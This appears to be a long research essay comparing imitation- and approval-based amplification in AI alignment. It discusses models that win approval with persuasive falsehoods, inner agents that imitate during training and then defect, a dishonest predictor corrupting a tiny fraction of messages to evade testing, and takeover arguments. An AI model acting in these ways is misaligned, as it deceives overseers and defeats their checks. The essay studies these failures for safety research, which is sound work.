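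Hubinger also said that if HCH could not do complex tasks, it would be uncompetitive (too weak to replace other AI systems), not unaligned. Dai answered that anyone could then make HCH aligned by telling the humans to answer only simple arithmetic questions. Calling HCH aligned therefore means little without saying how capable it is. Hubinger called this a good point and restated his claim, saying that an HCH built from actual humans with careful instructions is more likely to be too weak than unsafe. He also preferred to discuss HCH for a particular H, since nobody knows what strange arrangements a given level of ability might require.

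Given this concession, one should compare the two trees at equal usefulness. An approval tree whose models can choose only from answers that people wrote in advance might also be safe, but it might be weak. It is uncertain how useful HCH can be. Hubinger allows that it would fall short if some problems need flashes of insight that a tree of people cannot reproduce. He adds that the humans could be trained to split up problems, since only those who supply the training data need this skill.

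Another reader questioned whether safe humans would make a safe tree. Human society is also made of humans, the reader wrote, but it often does things that no single intelligent person would choose. In a bank run, for example, each depositor has a good reason to withdraw money, and together they ruin the bank. HCH would avoid some of these failures, since copies of one person have less reason to compete with each other. But copies also share blind spots, so a mistake that one makes about a certain kind of question may recur throughout the tree.

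In *AMA*, a 2021 online question-and-answer session, a questioner asked Christiano whether each H would care about some things more than about the task. An H with huge resources might think that some unrelated piece of information would do more good than a direct answer, or might deceive us for our own benefit, and a perfect imitator would reproduce this behaviour. Christiano mostly did not see a major problem. He pictured a managed process with contractors, supervisors and discussions of difficult cases, where developers collect data on the questions that matter and would notice if people gave strange answers. He expected that each H would make few decisions about values, and that most errors would not add up to the pursuit of some large goal. The questioner was not fully persuaded, because a person who would rather do something else and complies only to stay on the project already resembles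 a deceptive model.

Christiano's answer applies to HCH only if the supervision and discussion are part of what the model imitates. He did take seriously the question of whether heavily optimised outputs could make H behave malignly. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a commenter, probably Christiano, wrote that even a faithful simulation of HCH would not solve the problem, "since HCH is probably not aligned". The commenter did not explain why. If this was Christiano, who defined HCH, he was more doubtful about its safety than Hubinger was.

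### The missing argument for approval

Dai, summarising an earlier email exchange with Hubinger, Christiano and William Saunders (William_S), wrote that Saunders and presumably Christiano believed approval-based amplification could also be outer aligned. Dai did not really understand why, and Saunders had acknowledged that he still owed a fuller argument for why it would not fail.

Saunders does not appear to have published that argument, and his comments on Hubinger's post are more modest. He agreed that imitation seemed safer and wanted to use it as much as possible, with approval as a fallback, but he thought the difference was less clear-cut than Hubinger had presented it. Hubinger's safety case already relies on restricting what the humans do. For example, they must not search through possible texts for the one that would win the most approval, because that would put approval-seeking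 back into the tree. Saunders expected that specifying such restrictions while keeping the system highly capable could take significant further alignment work.

Saunders also proposed restrictions for approval. An automatic check could discard any answer outside a class that people consider safe. In debate, for example, each move might have to come from a library of human-written sentences or quote a human-written text directly. A sceptical judge could reject anything he or she did not understand, and a model of that judge could reject anything unlike the training data. Saunders admitted that he had not worked this out in detail and that it might fail in some obvious way. These checks would leave M fewer answers to choose from, but D could still pass all of them if it uses familiar words and H believes he or she understands it.

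### Rating an answer by its distance

One proposal would turn approval into imitation. H writes an answer first, then reads M's answer and rates how close the two are. Call H's own answer X_H and the distance between two answers d. H's rating is then

r(X) = −d(X, X_H),

which is highest when M gives exactly the answer that H wrote. If H always answers a given question in the same way, a perfect approval-seeker becomes a perfect imitator, and the limit is HCH again.

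If H's answers vary, the match is not exact. M doesn't know which answer H wrote this time, so its best strategy is to give the answer that is closest on average. Suppose the overseer from the earlier example writes A (the disk filled up) 60% of the time and B 30% of the time. If the rating is 1 for the same answer and 0 for any other, M will always give A, while an imitator would sometimes give B or one of the overseer's careless guesses. The limit is a tree of humans who each give their most common answer, which could be better or worse than HCH.

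Hubinger doubted in January 2020 that the proposal would work, because H still reads M's answer before rating it. H might write that the disk filled up, then read M's detailed account of an intruder and begin to think that the two answers are closer than they are, or that H's own answer was wrong. Hubinger contrasted the proposal with a counterfactual oracle, a question-answering system that earns reward only when nobody reads its answer, and so has nothing to gain by influencing a reader. A program could compute the distance between the two answers without H reading M's, but then the method would be imitation with a different measure of error.

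In May 2020, Hubinger listed the same proposal as a possible way to recover HCH from approval, without repeating his doubts. The two positions are compatible because HCH is the limit if H actually rates by distance from an answer written beforehand, and his doubts were about whether a person can keep doing that after reading something persuasive.

Even if it worked, the proposal would lose most of the advantages of approval. H would have to be able to write a good answer before judging one, and M would score lower for naming a risk in the design document that H had missed.

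## Does the difference survive if the imitated human can search for answers?

Hubinger trusts HCH more than the approval tree because HCH contains only humans. But a human in HCH may use any method to find an answer. Suppose H is asked why the web server failed. H scores every explanation that anyone could write, consulting M about each, and returns the one with the highest score. A perfect imitator of H then gives the top-rated explanation, as a perfect approval-seeker would.

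Saunders made a similar argument in February 2019, almost a year before Hubinger ranked imitation above approval. He claimed that, with unlimited computing power, the two versions perform tasks in closely corresponding ways, and that approval training does not make a new class of tasks possible.

### Two updates that reach the same answer

Saunders starts with a question, Y, and a set of possible answers, such as the few moves available in an Atari game or every text of fewer than 100 characters. He calls the answer that Amp(M) rates highest X*, and he gives one training update for each version. The update that he labels imitation runs like this:

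1. Put Y to M, and call its answer X*.
2. Draw another answer, X, from the set of possible answers.
3. Ask Amp(M) how good X and X* are. If X scores higher, it becomes the new X*.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a chosen number of samples.
5. Adjust M so that it becomes more likely to answer X*.

His other update is the policy gradient. With unlimited computing and perfect distillation, both lead to

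M(Y) = the X that maximises r(X).

In the four-answer example, M would always give D, the false story about an intruder. The claim is about what is possible in principle, since no real overseer could score every possible text.

Step 3 produces the agreement. In this procedure, Amp(M) only judges answers to Y that came from elsewhere, and M copies the winner. Rohin Shah therefore objected that both updates belong to the approval version. The procedure would still work if any other reward, such as points in a video game, replaced Amp(M)'s verdict in step 3. Shah described it as reinforcement learning by random search, with a gradient step towards the best answer found.

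Wei Dai did not see why training M by imitation would make it look for X* at all. An imitator should give the answer Amp(M) would give. If Amp(M) searches only a little, perhaps because its designers think a longer search is unsafe, it may miss the top-rated answer, and M should miss it too. Hubinger later agreed with Shah and Dai, and counted both of Saunders's updates as approval-based.

Saunders replied that he had wanted to show how imitation could reach the same answer as approval. He also described how approval could reproduce imitation, by giving a reward of 1 to whatever Amp(M) demonstrated and 0 to everything else. With a weight of 1 on a recorded answer, the policy-gradient formula becomes the ordinary imitation update, ∇ log q(X). The remaining difference is whether the overseer or M wrote X.

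### A human who is free to search

Saunders's other reply does not depend on his first update. Saunders said that he had in mind a human who may do anything, including a search through all possible answers for the one that scores best. Imitation permits this by default. If H does it for every question, then

Amp(M)(Y) = the X that maximises r(X; Y, M),

and a perfect imitator satisfies the same equation as a perfect approval-seeker. The tree of humans then gives the same answers as the approval tree.

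Shah and Dai are right that Saunders's first update is not imitation, but his conclusion holds for an imitated human who searches without limit. Christiano made a similar point when Dai asked how amplification could match a reinforcement learner's creativity. He wrote that if one ignores alignment, H can run the whole search during amplification, which gives the method the same structure as reinforcement learning. The difficulty is searching without introducing harmful optimisation.

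The safety researcher Richard Ngo also sees the line between imitation and reinforcement learning as "blurrier" than he once thought. In *Solving hard scientific problems usually requires compelling insights*, he says this is why he finds the idea behind imitative amplification less compelling than he used to.

### How much search is too much

Most real searches would be far smaller. Suppose H collects several drafts, which vary as much as the overseer's usual answers do, and returns the one with the highest rating. With the earlier figures for the four answers, the results are:

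| Drafts compared | True answer (A or B) | Careless guess (C) | Persuasive falsehood (D) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 6.9 |
| 10 | 99% | 0% | 1% | 8.0 |
| 100 | 90.5% | 0% | 9.5% | 8.1 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0% | 63% | 8.6 |

H is more reliable with ten drafts than with one, because careless guesses drop out while D is still rare. A thousand drafts make H much less reliable than one does, although the average rating keeps rising. The example is invented, and the best number of drafts depends on how rare the persuasive falsehoods are.

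A cap of ten drafts would not keep H at the second row if M wrote the drafts. After one round, M has learned to give the best of ten. When H compares ten of M's answers in the next round, the winner is in effect the best of a hundred, and a round later it is the best of a thousand. AlphaGo Zero's search gets stronger each round in a similar way. To enforce the limit, developers would have to count drafts across rounds or take them from a source that training does not change.

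Dai asked whether training could use quantilisation instead of maximisation. A quantiliser picks at random from the best-rated fraction of a set of ordinary answers. If it picks from the top tenth of the overseer's usual answers, it gives B 99% of the time and D 1% of the time, and no answer can become more than ten times as likely as before. This guarantee also requires the set of ordinary answers to stay fixed, since otherwise the factor of ten applies again in every round.

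### Restrictions on the human

Imitation remains distinct from approval only if someone restricts what H does. Hubinger bans H from carrying out arbitrary programs, and Saunders bans H from searching for the most approved text. These bans overlap, because a person who follows a program step by step may be running such a search without knowing it.

Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* explains that a tree of people can run any program if each person can pass others work and pointers, which are labels for data that the person has not opened. Each person can then carry out one step and pass on the rest. Someone who only moves a number from one place to another cannot tell that the program as a whole is searching for persuasive lies.

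In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of Christiano's approach, could not see how a tree of many small agents would produce a powerful understanding without, in effect, "running AGI [artificial general intelligence] code that they don't understand". Christiano replied that misalignment results from specific optimisation pressures. He wants to start with weak agents that do no problematic optimisation, combine them in a way that adds none, and repeat. For this to work, whoever designs the combination has to recognise problematic optimisation, including the kind that no single person in the tree can see.

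A budget limits search even if nobody recognises that a search is happening. In one scheme that Ought describes, each question comes with a maximum number of calls to H. H decides how much of the budget each subquestion may use and gets back whatever is left over. HCH is the case with an unlimited budget. If each rating takes one call, a budget of a thousand calls lets H compare at most a thousand drafts. But in iterated amplification H calls copies of M, and after ten rounds one copy may stand in for 1,023 humans, so the same budget allows a much larger search.

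Low-bandwidth oversight, in which each human sees very little, limits the persuasive texts that a search can put in front of H. In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), Saunders reports Christiano's guess that H would probably be safe with 10⁸ possible inputs and probably unsafe with 10³⁰. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, 10⁸ inputs cover phrases of two words, and 10³⁰ cover phrases of about seven. Developers could in principle write down H's response to each of 10⁸ inputs and replace H with the resulting table. So the restricted humans could do only tasks that copies of such a table could do by working together.

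Saunders also described a middle option in which a team of safety researchers writes a manual on how to split up questions and trains people to follow it. The manual could include the ban on search. Dai objected that this makes safety depend on researchers noticing every serious problem in advance, which Christiano's approach had seemed to avoid. Saunders partly agreed, but noted that people can correct some mistakes that a table cannot, such as a typing error in a question.

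### What the restrictions cost

A translator who reads a whole sentence uses knowledge of both languages that nobody has written down as rules, and an H who sees only a few words at a time cannot use that knowledge. Christiano accepted this loss, provided that the system could learn to consult human translators safely. Saunders suggested in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* that searching over possible solutions might recover some of the lost performance. But search exposes H to persuasive texts, so restricting what H sees to protect H from them would increase the need for search.

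Dai raised a similar problem about creative insight. People sometimes work on a problem for years before a solution suddenly comes to them, and because they can't say how they found it, they can't split the work into steps for copies of M. Searching every possible solution would take far too long, and if the ratings were imperfect, it would probably select a bad one. Saunders thought human creativity is fairly safe because hidden habits of thought steer people towards harmless ideas and because people give up after a limited search. He understood Christiano's plan as using whatever habits people can describe, limiting the search and accepting worse solutions. Dai doubted that the result could compete with a reinforcement learner that develops its own habits.

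Saunders replied that H could build up the search over several rounds. Suppose H needs a string of 20 zeros and ones that satisfies some test. Trying every string takes about a million attempts, but strings of 10 take only 1,024. M could first learn to solve the short version and to estimate how likely a given beginning is to lead to a solution. H would then use these estimates to skip most of the 20-digit strings. Dai countered that H can use only the kinds of knowledge H knows how to ask for, and M might have learned a different trick that questions about beginnings would not reveal. Saunders thought the method needed only enough usable tricks to keep going, but he conceded that learning them imperfectly might cause alignment problems.

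*Aligning a toy model of optimization* (Christiano, June 2019) reduces the problem to a hypothetical box that accepts any program for scoring strings of n bits and returns the highest-scoring string, using only n times the compute needed to score one. For 100 bits, that is the compute of 100 evaluations instead of about 10³⁰. An engineer could build a powerful unaligned AI by using the box to find the policy that earns the most reward. Christiano asked whether the box could also be used to build an aligned AI that is just as capable, and said he would be fairly pessimistic about machine learning in general if the answer were no. He thought a single step of ordinary training was very similar to generating many options and keeping the best, though taking many small steps might help. If he is right, forbidding H to search avoids only part of the problem, because training is also a form of search.

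### Restrictions on the answers

Developers can restrict approval as well, by limiting the answers that M may give. M then learns to give

the X in S that maximises r(X; Y, M),

where S is the set of allowed answers. Saunders's suggestions, which include automatic checks, a library of human-written sentences and a sceptical judge, are all ways of choosing S.

The library gives developers the most control. If it has 10,000 sentences and each answer is one sentence, they could read every possible answer before training starts. Two-sentence answers allow 10⁸ combinations, as many as the inputs that Christiano guessed would be safe for H. Restricting answers is closely related to restricting inputs, because an overseer has to read an answer to judge it. Four-sentence answers allow 10¹⁶ combinations, too many for anyone to check.

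The library would rule out the detailed timeline that made D convincing, but not the bare sentence "An intruder shut the server down", which is true on other occasions and might well be in the library. The library could also make good answers harder to support. Saunders's version for debate also allows direct quotations, but only from texts that people wrote, so it would exclude the server's logs, which contain the best evidence for B.

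A judge who rejects unfamiliar or confusing answers leaves M more freedom but makes mistakes. Suppose the judge catches nine in ten persuasive falsehoods and passes all other drafts. In the table above, a search through 1,000 drafts would then return a falsehood about 9.5% of the time instead of 63%, but a search through 10,000 would bring the rate back to 63%. To keep the risk from rising, the judge's error rate has to fall about as fast as the number of drafts grows.

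Dai asked how Christiano's approach would deal with answers that exploit Amp(M), and Saunders offered two hopes. Amp(M) could spend more computation on each answer as the number of samples grows. This works if, for every misleading answer, there is some finite amount of computation with which any overseer would reject it. Amp(M) could also reject many answers that are probably good in order to keep out the few that are harmful. Saunders said that both hopes still needed a proper argument. He thought that imitation faced the same problem, which is true of the version he had in mind, where search is unrestricted.

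### Saunders's view in 2020

By 2020 Saunders preferred imitation, with approval as the fallback, but this preference depended on whether a task needs search. He believed imitation was more likely to be safe by default if people can solve a problem by splitting it up, without searching for the answer that wins the most approval. For example, the overseer could find a server fault by checking each machine in turn. Saunders had also told Dai and others that approval made some tasks much easier to work with and was easier to study in experiments with people.

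His main worry about imitation was how many tasks would need the fallback, and learning to split up questions might be one of them. In 2019 he had hoped that a system trained on both demonstrations and ratings would become better at this than the people who taught it. An imitator learns to split questions as those people do, and he did not know how it could find better strategies without searching for ones an overseer would approve.

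## What happens when the model cannot copy the overseer?

The case for imitation assumes that M can match or nearly match its overseer. Christiano doubted that realistic systems could. In *Against mimicry*, an essay on the website Arbital, he defended copying against its easier objections but called it "ultimately seriously flawed".

He began with an agent that predicts what its user would do and does exactly that. Such an agent won't plan to seize power unless its user would, and anyone can understand this guarantee. To answer the objection that no user is ever in an AI system's situation, a user can operate the system by remote control, and the system can learn from the recording. If the user controls the machine badly, another AI can handle the basic movements, and the system can learn from what the two do together. This second answer is a small step of amplification. Neither answer deals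 with the difference in abilities between people and machines.

### A robot that copies only the failures

Christiano imagines a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds on 95% of attempts, in about three seconds. On the other 5%, the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail in a way that looks almost exactly like the person's failures.

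The useful thing for the robot to do is to stack the blocks slowly. But the person never does that, so a slow success counts as a bad copy. Write p for the person's distribution of outcomes and q for the robot's. If the robot always fails, then

KL(q‖p) = 1 · ln(1 / 0.05) = ln 20 ≈ 3.0.

KL(q‖p) is infinite if the robot ever stacks slowly, even once in a thousand attempts, because the sum then contains a term that divides by the person's zero probability of stacking slowly. The robot that always fails is therefore the closest copy by this measure, which some later distillation methods use. KL(p‖q) is infinite whatever the robot does, because it divides by the robot's zero probability of a fast success, so it can't be used to rank the robot's options.

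| What the robot does | KL(q‖p) | KL(p‖q) | Chance of the same outcome as the person on one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails | 3.0 | infinite | 5% |
| Stacks slowly 95% of the time, fails 5% | infinite | infinite | 0.25% |
| Always stacks slowly | infinite | infinite | 0% |

Cloning still goes wrong when the model gives every outcome some probability, as real models usually do. Suppose the robot manages a fast stack once in a thousand attempts. KL(p‖q) is 6.36 if the robot fails on all the others, and 6.51 if it stacks slowly on 95% of attempts and fails on the rest. The person's record contains no slow stacks, so cloning moves all the spare probability to failure.

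Christiano adds that the robot is hardest to tell apart from the person when it always fails. Whether that is true depends on how the evaluator is scored. Suppose an evaluator watches one attempt, equally likely to be the robot's or the person's, and guesses whose it was. The best evaluator is right 97.5% of the time whether the robot always fails or stacks slowly on 95% of attempts. Constant failure makes the robot harder to identify only if the evaluator must also state how confident it is, as in the usual form of adversarial training, where one network learns to fool another. Stated confidence matters because the evaluator can be certain who built a ten-second stack but not who built a collapsed pile.

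Christiano concluded that developers cannot get the guarantee "the agent won't do anything I wouldn't do" and should not want it. A trained copy's behaviour depends on how it approximates a target it can't reach. He thought the sensible response was to fall back on maximisation. The robot could infer the person's goal and pursue it, or maximise a rater's score for how well its movements reproduce the intended behaviour.

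### An overseer that outgrows the model

Amplification can create this problem even if M copies perfectly at first. Amp(M) gets stronger every round, but M stays the same size, and at some point M may be unable to do in one pass what H and many copies of M do together. Wei Dai described this as Christiano's objection to imitation when explaining why Christiano and Ought had moved to approval. As Dai understood it, imitating HCH as closely as possible would give poor results beyond that point unless someone found a sophisticated definition of "close".

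The failed web server shows what can go wrong. Suppose the overseer can now trace such a failure to one of 1,000 configuration settings. It names the right setting 95% of the time, and otherwise replies that it could not find the cause. M is too small to trace the failure. M can identify that the disk filled up and where an engineer should look next, but the overseer never writes such a partial answer, because it either names the setting or reports that it found no cause. Suppose also that the overseer would rate the right setting 10, the partial answer 6, an admission of failure 2 and a wrong setting 0.

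| What training does | What M learns to answer | M's average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Minimises KL(p‖q) | A setting picked at random 95% of the time, an admission of failure 5% | about 0.1 |
| Minimises KL(q‖p) | Always an admission of failure | 2 |
| Maximises the overseer's rating | Always the partial answer | 6 |

Cloning trains M to answer as confidently as the overseer, but M cannot identify the faulty setting. It therefore spreads its probability evenly over all the settings and names a wrong one on about 95% of questions. Minimising KL(q‖p), where q is M's distribution and p is the overseer's, penalises wrong names so heavily that M stops naming a setting. Of the three methods, only approval trains M to give an answer that an engineer could use.

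Approval does well here partly because the overseer knows the right setting and can't mistake a wrong one for it. An overseer that has become more capable than M in every respect should be good at judging M's work, which favours switching to approval when M can no longer copy it. But the overseer may be more capable than M in only some respects.

Dai proposed that the overseer could instead teach at the learner's level, as a teacher does with a child. It could raise the difficulty of its answers by trial and error, back down when M stops learning, and then try to improve M's performance in some other way. In the example, the overseer would start writing the partial answer, which M could copy exactly. Dai got no reply on this point. His suggestion would keep imitation, but M would then approach a tree of people who give simpler answers than they could, rather than HCH as defined. The overseer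 would also be choosing its answers by how M responds to them, which is itself a search, though a much narrower one than a search for the most approved text.

Saunders's practical argument for approval was that it is easier to study in experiments with people. He based this on the size of the trees the experiments need and on experts who can know everything in the tree, and he cited Ought's experiments on reading comprehension.

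### Meeting the model halfway

In Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano had already described a procedure much like the one Dai wanted. He wanted it for systems that neither approval nor imitation seemed to suit. Approval seems suitable for weak systems, which are unlikely to fool the person rating them. Imitation seems suitable for very powerful systems, which can reproduce what a person does. Practical systems will probably be far above human level at some things and below it at others, so they may learn to manipulate people before they can imitate them.

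Copying a person's work for a day requires every ability the person uses that day, but misleading them may require only a talent for plausible stories. In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky made the related point that a person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. Likewise, it is easier to build a program that beats the nineteenth-century Go master Shusaku than one that plays so much like him that a scholar can't tell them apart. If this is right, developers can't count on using approval while M is harmless and then switching to imitation before M becomes persuasive.

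Christiano's procedure has three participants. Hugh is the human overseer, Arthur is the AI system in training, and Eva is another AI system that acts as an evaluator. Each round runs like this:

1. Hugh does the task, and tries to do it in a way that Eva will mistake for Arthur's.
2. Arthur makes an attempt, and tries to produce something that Eva will mistake for Hugh's.
3. Eva looks at the results and guesses who produced which.
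4. All three adjust to what happened.

Hugh may change how he does the task but must always succeed at it. Eva must learn well enough to distinguish success from failure. Arthur doesn't need to know anything about the task.

In the block-stacking example, Eva soon learns that fast stacks come from Hugh, so Hugh slows down to ten seconds. Eva can then no longer use speed to tell Hugh from Arthur, but she can guess that a collapsed pile is Arthur's, because Hugh nearly always succeeds. Arthur's best way to pass for Hugh is to stack the blocks slowly, which is what Hugh wanted, and nobody had to specify that slow stacking was acceptable.

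The rounds end when one of the participants is stuck. If Eva can no longer tell Hugh from Arthur, Arthur has learned the task. Otherwise, either Hugh can't succeed while looking like Arthur, or Arthur can't look like Hugh. Christiano describes the tasks that Arthur can learn as the "intersection" of Hugh and Arthur. A task is in the intersection unless Eva can learn to sort the ways of doing it into two sets, one containing no way that Hugh can learn and the other containing no way that Arthur can learn. The intersection may be much weaker than either Hugh or Arthur. For example, if Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, it includes no way of moving.

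In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano compares this procedure with an algorithm that Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng published in 2004. Their algorithm repeatedly finds a rule that separates the expert from every strategy the agent has tried, and trains the agent to satisfy that rule. Christiano imagines a video game in which the expert sometimes collects a star and the agent can't learn to. The rule may become "whoever collects a star is human", and an agent that chases stars may finish with very few points, even if it could have matched the expert's score by other means. In Christiano's version, the expert notices the rule and stops collecting stars. In harder games the expert may need to do more, such as directing an AI-controlled character with instructions like "move to point X" so that the movements don't look human.

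Christiano points out that researchers already do something similar informally, because they tend to choose tasks and ways of demonstrating them that their systems can copy. He also thinks the formal version is safer than maximising approval. Training scores Arthur only on Eva's guesses and never on consequences in the world, so the effort to get things done comes from Hugh. If Eva can recognise a catastrophe, she will take it as a sign that Arthur was responsible, since Hugh is unlikely to cause one, so Arthur has a reason to avoid it.

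The procedure takes a lot of Hugh's time, so Christiano suggests running it rarely once Arthur is in use. Most of Arthur's actions go ahead unchecked. Occasionally the system pauses before one of them, and Hugh, without seeing Arthur's choice, works out what he would do. Eva then guesses which action is whose, and Arthur gains a point if she is wrong and loses one if she is right. Arthur can't tell in advance which actions will be checked, so it should choose every action as if it will be checked.

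Hugh also has to understand Eva's rules well enough to avoid them, which gets harder as Eva becomes more capable. Christiano mentions that adversarial training needs Eva and Arthur to stay at roughly the same level. Yudkowsky thinks the evaluator has to be at least as smart as the system it judges, and asks how anyone would get one they could trust. Arthur learns by reinforcement from Eva's verdicts, so if Eva is too weak, Arthur can exploit her mistakes just as an approval-seeker can exploit H's. Meeting halfway therefore solves the problem of the blocks only by relying on a second strong AI system. The intersection would still need amplifying to reach Arthur's full abilities, and Christiano was less sure that amplification would work here than with approval.

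### Copying the reasons as well

A model may fail to copy because it lacks the ability, as the robot does, or because the recorded behaviour leaves out information it needs. For the second case, Christiano proposes in Arbital's *Imitation and justification* that people record their reasons along with their actions.

His example is Go. In a ladder, one player chases the other's stones diagonally across the board. A stone already in the path, called a ladder breaker, saves the fleeing stones. Good players see this in advance and don't start a chase they will lose, so a program trained only on moves may see many games without a ladder and have trouble working out what the breaker was for. If the player says "this stone is a ladder breaker", the program can learn the idea directly. The program learns to produce a reason with each move and discards the reason in actual play.

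The reasons also make mistakes easier to correct. If the program plays badly because it misjudges a living group of stones as dead, its reasons may show this. They also help an evaluator like Eva, who can give a low score to any complicated action that doesn't serve the goals a person would claim to have. Christiano extends the idea to an argument between two AI systems, Alice and Bob. Alice proposes and defends an action, and Bob criticises it. Nobody declares a winner, and both learn to argue as a person in their place would. But if people usually win these arguments, Eva may start using winning as evidence of being human, and the systems then learn to win as well.

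In amplification, the overseer's subquestions and the replies to them are already a record of reasons. M could learn to list the log files it would check before it names a setting. This helps if M failed because it didn't know where to look, since the record shows where. It helps much less if M can't combine the contents of forty log files, even when it knows the method. Christiano says that people may have to adjust their reasons so that the AI can learn them, and that copying a person may still be harder than solving the problem. He thought learning from reasons was a more direct way to deal with an AI that earns approval in unwanted ways, though he also suspected that this problem would not be serious for practical approval-directed systems.

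### Is a near copy safe?

A robot that knocks over blocks is merely useless, but a powerful model that copies people imperfectly might do something terrible. Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that advanced imitators would very probably not cause human extinction.

Cohen and Hutter's main argument is that an imitator that took control of humanity and let everyone die would be an extremely poor imitation of anyone, and easy to tell from a person. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. Better training pushes the model harder away from such behaviour, so anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to explain, step by step, how training would fail to prevent it. Cohen and Hutter examine six attempts to do so, most of which involve some part of the model taking over the whole.

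Cohen and Hutter trace one of these attempts to Yudkowsky. It starts from the fact that good prediction involves deciding what to think about. The part of the model that decides this would have accurate prediction as its goal, and might try to gain control of the world's resources to predict better. Cohen and Hutter answer that a part that plans must have beliefs about what its actions do. Its actions have only ever changed a computation inside a machine. A model of the world in which they do nothing else explains all its experience, and is simpler than one in which they also affect the world outside the machine. A part that believes the simpler model has no reason to try to affect that outside world.

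Another attempt adapts the argument about deception in *Risks from Learned Optimization*. A model might contain an agent that imitates people perfectly during training to avoid being changed, then acts on its own goals once developers release the model. Cohen and Hutter reply that the model must also contain a part that works out what a person would do. During training, the agent's only useful job is to pass on that part's output, which they say a rock could do just as well. Each update therefore pushes the model to put the agent's parameters to better use. They concede that this argument is not conclusive, partly because it depends on the model's architecture, and the two parts may share parameters.

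David Krueger suggested that "achieve this goal as well as possible" is often a simpler idea than "achieve this goal as a person would", so an imitator might learn the simpler one. Cohen and Hutter find it odd to suppose that a system could be smart enough to take over the world yet unable to tell human plans from optimal ones. Even the most careful people do not first take over the world to ensure a good result.

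These replies make a sudden takeover by a good imitator look unlikely. They are less reassuring about a poor one, since the main argument depends on an advanced imitator imitating well. They also concern only extinction, so they don't rule out an imitator that names wrong settings with great confidence. Amplification also weakens the replies, because M copies Amp(M), which may stand for a thousand people working together, and what no person has ever done is weaker evidence about what such a group would do. It's weak evidence even about individuals, since none has ever been in a position to take control of everyone else.

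Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues took a more cautious view of the same kind of model in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). They thought models trained purely to predict pose the easiest inner alignment problem they knew of, because prediction is a simple objective. But a predictor may predict what other AI systems would write, including malign ones, and its users may not notice. The danger grows when users ask for work that no person could have produced, because an AI is then the more plausible author.

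In an exchange with Yudkowsky, Hubinger also said that a model known only to behave like a trusted person is clearly not safe to amplify and probably not safe to train, because of the inner alignment problem. He would want to know that the model is trying to imitate the amplified person, and that its objective concerns only its own outputs, so that it gains nothing by seizing computers to imitate the person more accurately. Cohen and Hutter think that training will mostly produce a suitable model without extra work to ensure these properties.

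### Small errors in a large tree

Yudkowsky agrees that an exact copy of a good person would be as safe as the person. He asks how quickly that safety disappears as the copy becomes less exact, and thinks it depends on the kind of error. If the copy behaves just like Christiano with five fewer IQ points, he would trust it nearly as much as the original. If the copy is only good enough that a human judge can't tell it from a person, he wouldn't trust it with anything the judge can't check. For example, a program it writes to solve a Rubik's Cube might also use the computer's memory chips to send phone signals, and no judge would notice.

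In amplification, M copies a system that contains imperfect copies, and the next M copies a system that contains copies of those. Yudkowsky asks for evidence that goodness survives at every stage. If the copies' errors are random and independent, H can reduce them by asking several copies and taking the majority answer. If each copy gets one question in a hundred wrong and H asks three, the chance that at least two are wrong is about 0.03%. But all the copies are the same M, so they may all make the same mistake, in which case asking three leaves the chance at 1%. And if some part of M is choosing when to err, it can make its errors on the questions that matter most.

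Errors of this last kind are very hard to catch by testing. Yudkowsky imagines a tree that sends a quadrillion messages, and a dishonest predictor that needs to corrupt only a billion of them. The predictor can then follow the honest distribution except for one part in a million of its probability. Each time developers compare it with a real person's message, the odds that it is honest fall by a factor of only 0.999999. After n comparisons they have fallen by

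0.999999ⁿ ≈ e^(−n / 1,000,000),

so it takes about seven million comparisons to reach odds of a thousand to one against it. In the scheme Yudkowsky was criticising, each comparison takes a person a day, which makes some 19,000 years of work. Catching every dishonest member of a group of a million predictors would take about 14 million comparisons. Christiano's best guess was that a cleverer method could expose each bad predictor with a roughly constant number of samples, under plausible assumptions, but he did not give the method.

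The two also disagree about what safety requires. Christiano accepts that perfect imitation isn't plausible and that he can't rely on it. He wants a smarter overseer that can see inside M's reasoning to check that M is not optimising for anything harmful. Training can then continue on imperfect copies that "mess up all over the place" without turning against anyone. On this view, a weak copy is less competent but not less safe, like the robot with its collapsed piles. The disagreement is therefore about whether developers can rule out directed errors by inspection. If they can't, low average error is very weak evidence of safety.

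Even if imitation could be made accurate enough, Yudkowsky expects it to arrive too late. He argues that a model that can copy people this well must have all their abilities, so by the time anyone can build it, someone else will have built a dangerous AI by an easier route. Christiano agrees that exact imitation is harder than outperforming people, which is another reason he doesn't depend on it.

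### Can a copy keep learning?

In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Byrnes (2026) argues that imitation with present methods can't capture at all how people develop new concepts and build on them over months and years. An excellent copy of someone's behaviour today may still lack the process that will change that behaviour.

Byrnes's example is a program that learns the Atari game Breakout by reinforcement, starting from random play. Suppose another model watches it improve over a million steps, learning to predict each next move. Training then stops, and the model continues on its own. Byrnes thinks it may play about as well as the program it watched, but won't go on improving as the program would have. The program learned by changing its weights, the numbers that store what it knows. The imitator's weights are now fixed, so to keep improving, it would have to reproduce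 millions of steps of the program's learning within its temporary working memory. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, can't do this, though an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power could, because it could consider every possible program, including the one it was watching.

Byrnes applies this to an ordinary person, Joe. A language model can imitate Joe today, and it can imitate Joe after a month of studying category theory, because others have written about category theory. But it can't imitate how Joe changes over that month in a way that would extend to years spent creating a new field. Byrnes does not conclude that language models are dumb or can't become superintelligent.

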